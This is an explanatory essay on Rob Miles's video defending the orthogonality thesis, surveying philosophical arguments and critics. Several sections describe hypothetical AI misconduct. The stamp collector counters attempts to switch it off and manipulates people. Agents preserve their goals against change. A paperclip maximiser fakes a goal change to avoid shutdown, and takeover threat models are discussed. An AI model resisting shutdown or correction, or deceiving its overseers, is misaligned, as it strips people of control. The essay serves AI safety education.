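# Rob Miles's defence of the orthogonality thesis in "Intelligence and Stupidity"

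## The video and the comments it answers

*Intelligence and Stupidity* is a 2018 YouTube video by Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Viewers had been telling Miles that a truly intelligent machine would never pursue a stupid goal. In reply, he defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal (a goal an agent has for its own sake).

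Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, before starting his own channel. Viewer donations and a grant fund the work. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), he said he chose YouTube because people tend to credit books for ideas they got from blog posts or videos, so these formats have more influence than people acknowledge.

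Miles's own channel has a large audience for such a technical subject. The notes to *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*, an interview that the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show released in March 2024, list 145,000 subscribers and about 600,000 views for his most popular video, so *Intelligence and Stupidity* had at most that many views by then. In 2025 Miles put the total time people had spent watching the channel at about 773,000 hours, and estimated that his AI videos for Computerphile had drawn roughly twice that.

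Those numbers understate his standing within the field. For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), Marcus Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best, and all of them named Miles first. Three told him they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. The poll was informal, and another video maker objected that Miles comes to mind first mainly because he was the earliest.

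### The stamp collector

The comments stem from a thought experiment that Miles presented in an eight-minute Computerphile video. TheTVDB (2020), a television database, lists the video as *Deadly Truth of General AI?* and dates it to 17 June 2015. Miles imagined a machine with an internet connection and a single goal, to collect stamps. It can act on the world only by sending packets, the small bundles in which data travels over the internet. The machine predicts how many stamps each possible combination of packets would yield, then sends the combination it predicts would yield the most.

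Nick Hay set out the same design in *The Stamp Collecting Device*, an article quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Nick J. Hay, M.S.* Hay's device runs for one year. It contains a model of the universe that captures how likely each state of the world is, predicts incoming packets and simulates the effects of outgoing ones. For every possible sequence of packets, the model predicts the final state of the world and the number of stamps collected. The device then outputs the sequence with the highest predicted number of stamps, without considering anything else about the outcome.

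Nobody could build this machine as described, because a single packet of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum size, can take 2^12,000 different forms, far too many for any computer to check one at a time. The machine's foresight is a premise of the thought experiment, which is about what the machine would do with it.

Stamp collecting is a harmless hobby, but the machine is dangerous because it ranks sequences of packets only by how many stamps they would bring in. Some sequences would place ordinary orders with dealers and bring in a few hundred stamps. A sequence that emptied strangers' bank accounts to pay for the orders would bring in more, and one that took over the world's printing works would bring in more still. Harm to people does not lower a sequence's score. The machine picks the highest-scoring sequence from an enormous list, so nothing limits it to what its owner would recognise as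 collecting. In Miles's telling, it eventually turns the entire world into stamps.

The stamp collector's owner would presumably try to switch it off at some point. But a machine that is off collects no stamps, so sequences that keep people away from the switch score higher than sequences that do not. Miles explained this to Clearer Thinking by comparing it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo acts only on the board, so a person who plays against it will lose only the game and can still turn the program off afterwards. For a system that acts in the world at large, the off switch and the people near it are part of the board, and the system can foresee and counter an attempt to shut it down like any other move. Miles added that a weak system with the wrong goal is not a huge problem. The stamp collector is dangerous because its goal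 leaves out nearly everything people care about and it is extremely capable of achieving that goal.

### What the viewers objected

Many viewers did not believe in that combination. Some said that the stamp-collecting device itself was stupid, because it pursues one thing, ignores everything else and misses the obvious fact that stamps are not that important. They thought it made no sense to call such an idiot a superintelligence, which means a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If they are right, the machine is much less dangerous, since an idiot is unlikely to outmanoeuvre the people trying to unplug it.

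Other viewers understood that Miles was using "intelligence" to mean skill at choosing actions that achieve a goal, whatever the goal is, but they objected to this definition. They held that real intelligence requires complex goals, so a system with a goal as simple as "more stamps" is not intelligent, however well it performs.

A related complaint was that a truly intelligent being chooses its own goals, whereas the stamp collector keeps the one its builder gave it. This is harder to dismiss as a dispute over words, because it implies something about how a machine would behave. If it became clever enough, it would examine its assigned goal, judge it inadequate and choose another.

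Other viewers argued that moral reasoning takes intelligence, so a generally intelligent machine should be capable of it, and a superintelligence should do it better than humans do. They concluded that there is nothing to worry about. They said little about the step from working out what is right to doing it, and much of the later dispute about the orthogonality thesis concerns that step.

A few viewers guessed that if a superintelligence decides the right thing to do is to kill us all, then that is the right thing to do. The other objections all give some reason to doubt that the catastrophe would happen. These viewers accepted that it might happen, but denied that it would be a mistake. They treated the machine as a moral authority whose judgment outranks ours solely because it is more intelligent.

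Miles thinks all of these comments rest on one mistaken belief, that high enough intelligence limits what an agent can ultimately want.

### How common the intuition is

YouTube commenters are not a random sample of any population. Two psychologists, Myers and Everett, provide better evidence on whether ordinary people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Their paper, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. They pre-registered all nine, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

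The most telling studies use a before-and-after design. In one, 739 people in the UK read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Half of them read that the agent had very low intelligence. Participants rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent was, on scales from 1 to 7. They then read that a breakthrough (in machine learning for OmegaAI, a new pill for Tom) had rapidly raised its intelligence to a superhuman level, and rated it again. Although they read nothing about a change in values, their morality ratings rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and, going by the reported coefficients, about 1.1 points for OmegaAI.

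The word "moral" is ambiguous, however, and a participant might only have meant that a more intelligent machine would know more about human morals, which hardly anyone disputes. So in a later study with 362 people, Myers and Everett asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. For competence, they asked how well the agent understands moral norms, predicts good and bad outcomes and explains its judgments. For motivation, they asked how much it cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards, which is almost exactly Miles's definition.

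Competence rose steeply after the jump in intelligence, by about 2.4 points for both man and machine. But motivation rose too, and more for the machine. In a final study, 365 people rated directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased", instead of giving repeated ratings. The table gives the results of both studies as Cohen's *d*, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

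| Effect of the jump in intelligence on | AI, rated before and after | Human, rated before and after | AI, asked directly | Human, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +1.07 | +0.56 | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | +1.05 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | +0.29 | +0.46 | +0.20 |

The effects on moral motivation and on trust in the AI are large. Myers and Everett also ran versions in which each participant saw only one description, of an agent either high or low in intelligence, and participants again rated the smarter agents more moral. So the effect probably doesn't come only from asking people the same question twice with a dramatic announcement in between, which encourages them to change their answer. In two of the pilot studies, the AI started out comparable to current models, and participants still expected it to become more moral.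 This suggests that the ratings don't just reflect a belief that caring about anything takes some minimum intelligence, which an AI of "very low" intelligence may seem to lack.

Participants also rated agents with high morality as more intelligent than agents with low morality. In the before-and-after study, a jump in morality raised perceived intelligence more than a jump in intelligence raised perceived morality. The viewers who called the stamp collector an idiot made a similar inference, although they were judging a silly goal rather than a bad character.

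The participants differed from Miles's commenters about danger. They trusted the smarter AI a good deal more, but they did not become reliably less afraid of it, and on average they did not conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In the before-and-after study with the split question, people saw the smarter AI as very slightly less dangerous, but the evidence for that change is weak. Participants in the final study, who were asked directly, expected it to be more dangerous. Several of the other studies found no effect on how dangerous people thought AI was. Myers and Everett suggest that people hold two expectations with opposite effects on perceived danger, that a smarter AI can do more harm and that it has less wish to.

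The participants were mainly British and were reacting to a few paragraphs about an imaginary system, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds in other countries or among people dealing with a real system. By contrast, earlier research that Myers and Everett discuss found that people associate superhuman intelligence with immorality when a person gets it from a brain implant or similar technology.

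Survey data cannot show whether the intuition is wrong, so Myers and Everett go too far in calling it a "moral illusion". They do also say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. Philosophers as far back as Socrates have defended something like the viewers' position. The participants may also have been generalising sensibly from the AI systems they know, since more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgments. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety training. If they are right about the cause, people who credit the intelligence itself are roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason, and would misjudge a capable system that lacked the training.

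## The argument that a terminal goal cannot be stupid

Miles answers his viewers by asking what makes anything stupid. He goes through beliefs, actions and goals, and concludes that a terminal goal cannot be stupid at all. In the video the argument comes as a string of examples. As numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. No ought-statement follows from is-statements alone. An is-statement describes how the world is, was, will be or would be. An ought-statement says how the world should be or what someone should do.
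2. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it chooses actions that achieve its goals. This takes skill at is-questions, such as what the world is like and what would happen if the agent did this or that. The agent uses the answers to settle one ought-question, what to do next.
3. A belief can be stupid relative to the evidence, and an action relative to a goal. An instrumental goal, which an agent has because it helps to achieve another goal, can be stupid relative to a terminal goal.
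4. A terminal goal serves no further goal, so there is nothing to judge it against.
5. Therefore a terminal goal cannot be stupid.
6. Therefore more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal goal.

Miles illustrates the first step with the weather. "It is snowing" and "it is cold when it snows" together imply "it is cold outside", which is another is-statement. "It is snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" sounds just as natural, but it leaves out a premise. If someone keeps asking why, the answers are that it is cold and that people who go out in the cold without a coat freeze to death, which are still is-statements. The advice follows only once somebody adds the ought-statement that you ought to stay alive. An agent's goals play this role in Miles's scheme.

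Miles uses snow again for the third step. A man who looks out at a snowman and concludes that it is a warm, sunny day has a stupid belief, because the evidence is in front of him. If he then goes out without a coat to sunbathe, that is stupid too. But if he has just come out of a sauna and wants to cool down, leaving the coat behind is sensible. The action and its consequences alone are not enough to tell whether he is being stupid. Miles thinks that when people call an action stupid without mentioning a goal, they are assuming normal human goals.

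An instrumental goal can be stupid only relative to the goal it serves. For someone who wants to reach a distant town, finding a railway station is a good instrumental goal and finding a pogo stick is a stupid one, though the pogo stick might be a fine choice for someone who wants to have fun. Miles thinks stamp collecting seems a stupid terminal goal only because it would be a stupid means to the things humans want. The stamp collector would find human concerns equally stupid because they produce few stamps.

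Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the distinction precise in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. His model agent has a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a probability *P* of each outcome given each action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of *U*(outcome) × *P*(outcome given action)

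Suppose your sister has pneumonia. She survives with probability 0.9 if you give her penicillin and 0.3 if you don't. If her survival is worth 1 to you and her death 0, penicillin scores 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0.3. You want to give her penicillin only because of those probabilities, so new facts about the drug could change your mind about giving it, but they would not change how much you want her to live. An agent who wants her dead, with the utilities reversed and exactly the same beliefs, would score penicillin at 0.1 and doing nothing at 0.7. That agent would withhold the penicillin despite understanding medicine as well as you do.

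### Where the argument comes from

Most of this argument predates 2018. Miles calls the first step Hume's guillotine, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality reason about God or human affairs and then slip from "is" to "ought" without explanation. He asked how an "ought" could follow from claims of an entirely different kind.

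Hume anticipated Miles's account of stupidity in the same book. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he allowed only two senses in which a desire can be unreasonable. It can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person can choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise reason can neither justify nor condemn it. Hume accepted that, on this view, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be unreasonable.

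Hume's first sense points to a small flaw in Miles's fourth step. Someone whose ultimate aim is to please Zeus is mistaken about the world, so that terminal goal can be judged against the facts. This does not help the viewers much, because stamps exist and the goal of collecting them does not depend on the same kind of mistake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He described intelligence and final goals (his term for terminal goals) as axes along which possible agents can freely vary. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is roughly what Miles means. He wrote that one can easily conceive of an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

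Bostrom is more careful than Miles about the corners of the graph. Miles says that agents can sit anywhere on it, including very weak agents with complex, human-compatible goals. Bostrom thought that this might be impossible, because complex goals require memory. A thermostat, for example, doesn't have enough memory to represent a concern for fair elections. He also noted that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he added that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal may still be hard in practice.

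Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, went further in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) and called the thesis false if taken literally. He defended a narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal would be too complex, for example, if the agent took twenty years to check what it was, because such an agent could not function. Armstrong's version covers only highly intelligent agents, so it avoids Miles's overreach about less intelligent ones.

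Armstrong also described ways to build such an agent, which Miles's video mostly leaves out. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. It works with any reward signal, so its goal can be anything measurable. However, no computer can run AIXI, so it shows only what is possible in theory.

Miles's argument from oracles is closer to practice. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects one to an AI of human-level ability that has some goal G. The AI asks what each possible decision would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. Together, the two systems make a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence is compatible with only a few goals therefore has to say that nobody could build an oracle, which is a strong claim. A critic could still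 argue that a system capable of such answers would have goals of its own and might withhold some answers.

One of Armstrong's arguments is a question he credits to an unnamed online commentator: how good at chess would a chess computer have to be before it started feeding the hungry? Miles asks almost the same question about his stamp-collecting machine: how good must it be at working out which packets bring in stamps before it stops caring about stamps and starts caring about hunger?

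The question is rhetorical and serves to make the other side explain its view. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, opens with the same aim. Armstrong wrote that the paper would succeed if people who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality had to argue for that assumption. Chess is a somewhat unfair example because a program can become unbeatable without representing hunger or people at all. Miles's version is better because the stamp collector models the whole world, including hungry people.

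### Knowing and wanting

Miles says that Hume's guillotine separates intelligence from goals. It cannot do this by itself, because it is about which statements follow from others, while the orthogonality thesis is about which minds can exist.

The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), shows that Hume's point is a modest one, an instance of the general rule of logic that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything that was not in its premises. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that this rule needs a repair, because "It is snowing" does entail "either it is snowing or you ought to wear a coat". But any other words could replace the "ought" there and the argument would still be valid. The repaired rule is that an "ought" can follow from an "is" only when it is replaceable in this way.

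The rule also doesn't show that there are no moral facts. "Fritz is a bachelor" does not entail "Fritz has no wife" by logic alone, but it does once we add the definition of "bachelor". Moral words might have definitions of this kind. Hume himself defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, which makes it a matter of fact about people. On such a view, a machine good enough at answering is-questions could find out what is right.

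Miles grants that the stamp collector understands human ethics perfectly, but says that it uses this knowledge only to get stamps by manipulating people. His argument requires that knowledge does not produce desire. This is close to the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs cannot move an agent to act without some desire.

Miles never states this as a separate premise, and it is hard to notice because he counts morals, values, goals and wants all as ought-statements. But believing that you ought to feed the hungry is different from wanting to feed them. Hume distinguished the two: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it."

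Philosophers still dispute the theory, and ordinary cases do not settle it. Suppose a woman learns how factory farms treat pigs and no longer wants to eat pork. A Humean will say that she already cared about animal suffering and has now learned that producing pork causes it. An opponent will say that learning the truth gave her a new desire. The logic of ought-statements does not settle which of them is right.

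Bostrom saw that the Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis, but he argued that there were three ways the thesis could hold without it. The philosopher John Danaher examined them in a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), and was unimpressed.

First, even if moral beliefs motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Danaher doubts this because he thinks a moral belief would supply a decisive reason and so would motivate very strongly. But people regularly break promises they sincerely believe they should keep, so any motivation moral beliefs provide evidently isn't always enough.

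Bostrom also suggested that an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring beliefs that would motivate it. Danaher finds this strange, since having accurate beliefs seems to him part of being intelligent. It is not so strange for a machine like the stamp collector, which needs information about people's moral beliefs to predict what they will do but rarely needs to determine whether those beliefs are true.

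Finally, a mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Bostrom adds that the thesis would still hold in that case if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal. Danaher rightly objects that this just restates the thesis.

The orthogonality thesis requires the Humean theory to be true only of some minds at each level of intelligence, not of every mind. The stamp collector ranks actions by stamps alone, and no prediction it makes, about morality or anything else, changes that rule. Beliefs could motivate humans directly without motivating a machine with this design. Armstrong similarly remarks that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die. He asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different, and a critic of the thesis has to explain why it would be.

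### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom's caveat is that very low intelligence rules out some goals, and Danaher asked whether very high intelligence might rule out others. The lower limit comes from things like limited memory, and more intelligence only loosens it. An upper limit would need another source, and the usual candidate is that some desires are too irrational for a very intelligent agent to keep.

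The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. So on Sunday he will choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday arrives. His preference doesn't rest on any false belief about Tuesdays.

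Parfit thought the preference irrational. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, published in *Cogito* in 1995, he explained that we have a reason not to prefer the agony on Tuesday, because it will be much worse, and that its coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. *Reasons and Persons* contrasts two theories. On the Instrumental theory, no desire is irrational, and we have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires. On the Critical theory, which Parfit defended, some desires are irrational in themselves. He suggested that wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else might be one.

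Miles takes the Instrumental side when he claims that there is nothing to judge a terminal goal against. He doesn't defend this claim, and if Parfit is right it is false, because the facts about what we want can give us reasons not to want it. Turning the world into stamps would then plausibly be an irrational goal.

Bostrom takes no stand on whether the Tuesday man is irrational, and claims only that he need not be unintelligent. Danaher calls this a "dubious definitional game". He argues that if the example works at all, it works because anyone very skilled at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his own future agony.

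Who is right depends on the details of the story. The philosopher Richard Chappell distinguishes several versions in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. Before Tuesday he books a painful operation for that day, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. He keeps wrecking his own plans, so it makes some sense to call him a poor planner as well as irrational.

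The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Chappell is answering, describes a man who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk on hot coals. He hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so he is neither irrational nor unintelligent when he schedules his pain for that day.

Chappell's own version is the hardest for defenders of the preference. This man never changes his mind, his pain feels the same every day, and he discounts Tuesdays only because they are Tuesdays. If he must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will be tricked into thinking is a Wednesday and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday, he will choose the Tuesday. Chappell finds this as irrational as ever, and it is hard to disagree. But the man predicts his suffering correctly and can plan for it without working against himself, so by Miles's measure he could have any level of intelligence. Danaher would have to say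 that seeing the agony clearly enough would make the man care about it, which is the point on which Humeans and their opponents disagree.

The post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* also uses the Tuesday man against Bostrom, but Parfit's own view of motivation complicates that argument. He told *Cogito* that beliefs about reasons do not necessarily motivate, and gave the example of a person so depressed that she cares about nothing, who can still believe she has a reason to act. On his view, a machine could work out that its goal was irrational and still pursue it.

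So Miles hasn't shown that terminal goals can't be stupid, as he claims, if "stupid" covers Parfit's kind of irrationality. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this claim. It requires only that a goal that is irrational in Parfit's sense need not make an agent worse at getting what it wants.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

Some of Miles's viewers would say that his argument succeeds only because of how he defines intelligence. If intelligence is effectiveness at achieving any goal, then of course a silly goal doesn't count against it.

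Miles replies that people can use the word "intelligent" however they want. If the stamp collector gets around every obstacle and finds strategies nobody had thought of, you may refuse to call it intelligent, "but you're still dead". He prefers his own definition because it captures the ability to get things done in the world, which is why people worry about such machines. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes its own measure, answers a similar complaint by noting that no consensus definition exists for a new one to violate.

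Armstrong thought "efficiency" was a better term than "intelligence", which he kept only because it was established. The wording matters because it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task.

Miles's reply settles the argument about the word "intelligent", since refusing to call a machine intelligent does not make anyone safer. It doesn't show that the machine is possible, because the reply begins with "if" and a definition can't show that the condition is met. We can define a fast car as one that covers ground quickly, whatever it runs on, and still find that nobody can build a fast one that runs on firewood. For the same reason, the thesis is not simply true by definition, and the case that such agents can exist has to come from designs like Armstrong's. The viewers' intuition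 isn't only about the word either, since Myers and Everett's participants shared it even when told to use a definition like Miles's.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who debated the thesis at length with the philosopher Lance Bush, objects instead that the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make the thesis trivially true are bad and unhelpful. She thinks the thesis is false, and would be trivial even if it were true. She argues that knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals, and that some goals are much harder to instil in an AI than others because the relevant training data is harder to find.

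*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the same separation of knowledge from values. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, whereas classical decision theory assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. Yudkowsky's model makes the same assumption by listing probabilities and utilities as separate items.

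These are good reasons to expect intelligence and goals to be related in the minds that evolution or training produces. They do not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that the combinations are possible in principle. Belrose's complaint is strongest against anyone who treats that possibility as a forecast, because a definition can be used to show that a strange agent could exist without helping to estimate how likely one is.

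Her objection has less force against the weaker wording of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which is roughly that being very capable and very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goals, such as human welfare. That could be true even if intelligence and goals usually influence each other. It would also be enough to answer the viewers who thought there was no need to worry about a superintelligence because it would be skilled at moral reasoning.

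## Whether a smarter agent would revise its goals or act morally

Some of Miles's viewers had said that a truly intelligent machine would choose its own goals. Miles agrees about instrumental goals, since the stamp collector has to work out for itself whether to order from dealers or empty bank accounts. But he denies that it would choose a new terminal goal. He compares that to willingly taking a pill that will make you want to murder your children, which he says nobody would want to do, apart from bizarre edge cases.

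### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent that wonders whether another goal would be better needs some standard to compare them by, and the standard it has is its present goal. Suppose the stamp collector considers switching to feeding the hungry. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two futures by the number of stamps in them. If it keeps its goal, an extremely capable machine will go on collecting stamps. If it switches, that machine will spend its time on food. With *U* as the agent's present utility function, it should switch only if

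expected *U* after switching > expected *U* after not switching

and this is rarely true, because an agent that no longer cares about *U* will usually do less for it.

Bostrom calls the resulting motive goal-content integrity. He considers it more fundamental than self-preservation for software, because losing one copy does little harm to the software's goal if another copy carries on. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives an everyday example in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to let that desire change, because you might then join the other side.

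The pill makes the conclusion look more obvious than it is, because nearly everyone finds murder horrifying. People do sometimes knowingly change what they value for its own sake. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. She may already want to become a person who loves someone that way. Bostrom also suggests that people let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. Neither explanation applies to a machine with a single explicit goal.

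Bostrom lists four situations in which even a very capable agent might change its final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals, and it wants to make an impression on them, for instance by coming to value keeping its word so that they will trust it in a deal.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
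- Part of its utility function costs more to store than it is likely to be worth.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, analyse the first situation with game theory. A machine would benefit if a woman, Alice, were nice to it, so it promises her a reward. Alice isn't nice, because she can see that the machine will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards. If the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly lower its utility, and Alice can check that it has done so, she will trust the promise and be nice. The machine ends up better off even by its old utility function.

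The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Most of this literature uses it as the example instead of a stamp collector. The machine fears that its programmers will turn it off, so it changes its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to.

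Cases like this show that Miles goes too far when he adds that a goal you rationally want to change was never a terminal goal. Making paperclips was the machine's terminal goal until the machine changed it. But such cases offer little protection against the stamp collector, because they require other agents who can at least partly observe the machine's goals and whose treatment of it matters. Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis applies in full to a machine that is by far the most powerful agent. A weaker machine might serve its old goal even better by faking the change, if it could.

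The reasoning behind Miles's pill applies to good goals as well as bad ones. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses almost the same thought experiment to make a more hopeful argument. Her "Psychopathy Pill" would make people stop caring about babies, and she says that people with a moral sense would refuse it even for a reward. She argues that a superintelligence with a human-friendly moral sense could likewise decide not to delete that moral sense. It would have to identify with those values wholeheartedly, and she doubts it would if people had forced them on it. Miles's distinction between terminal and instrumental goals supports part of this. If a machine follows moral rules only to avoid punishment, they are instrumental goals, and it has no reason to keep them once the threat is gone.

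### Whether a general intelligence would outgrow its goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that goal preservation looks plausible only on a narrow view of intelligence. They examine the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
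3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first, it means the general intelligence humans have, only more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is Miles's sense of the word. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop. A superintelligence should be able to do the same.

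If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. AlphaGo is skilled at Go but threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything except the game. To become dangerous, it would have to consider options outside the game, such as bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why a machine that had it wouldn't also question its goal.

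Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a massively improved AlphaGo. People who worry about existential risk expect such a machine to realise that it could rob a bank to pay a bribe, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon say these people don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to expect the first set of thoughts but not the second.

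The division between accessible and inaccessible thoughts is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. The accessible thoughts are predictions about what would help the machine win, while the supposedly inaccessible ones are mostly value judgments that don't help. One of the latter, that world domination may cause suffering, is a prediction. A superintelligent Go player would surely make it, if only because suffering people might resist, but on Miles's account the player would not mind the suffering.

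The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, and that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that humans can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that this is true. He applies the same distinction to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. He says the claim is false to the Go machine because "negative utility" means fewer wins to it.

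That last step doesn't follow, because a machine that understood English would know that Müller and Cannon were not talking about Go. Häggström's other answer is better. He says the machine could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and still not care.

He also accepts that a superintelligence might sometimes reflect on its final goal. But it would rarely or never change the goal as a result, except in special situations like this one. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise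 in Sweden. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it obeys.

So the machine completely abandons its goal, but it does so for the sake of paperclips and never comes to see ecosystems as more valuable. But Häggström notes that the bargain seems to fail if the agent follows functional decision theory, a controversial approach partly intended to make agents immune to such blackmail.

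The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclip maximisation as its goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". Miles argues in the same way when he says that a goal you want to change was not terminal. Häggström later admits that his answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. Someone who thinks that every sufficiently intelligent mind would outgrow its paperclip goal rejects that assumption.

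Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise goals they once held for their own sake. Häggström suggests that we do this because we are confused about what we want, but he offers little evidence. However, the human case shows only that a general intelligence can revise its goals, and to refute the orthogonality thesis Müller and Cannon would have to show that it must. They read the thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. His version requires only that some agents at each level of intelligence keep their goals, whether or not they reflect on them. Müller and Cannon also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage, which is most of what Miles was warning about.

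### From knowing what is right to doing it

Miles accepts that a superintelligence might be better than humans at moral reasoning, but not that this would make it want to do what is right. His critics think moral reasoning and the desire to act morally are more closely connected than he does.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, argues from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that this helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He argues that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, it would be better to keep anyone who didn't share your values ignorant, a conclusion he can't accept. He adds that most academics who supported the Nazis were mediocre, and that the Allies won partly because the more moral side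 attracted smarter people.

Aaronson therefore believes at most in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips could exist, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals normally diverge that far only when somebody has made an effort to separate them.

Aaronson grants that such a machine is possible, so his claim about what usually happens is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom states it. The historical evidence for his claim is mixed. Many of the scientists he credits to the Allies were Jewish and would have had to flee the Nazis whatever their moral insight. Education may also improve behaviour without changing anyone's ultimate goals. One commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* thought many failures to cooperate come from stupidity as well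 as malice. Aaronson also describes moral progress as a broadening of empathy, which requires some empathy to start with, and the stamp collector has none.

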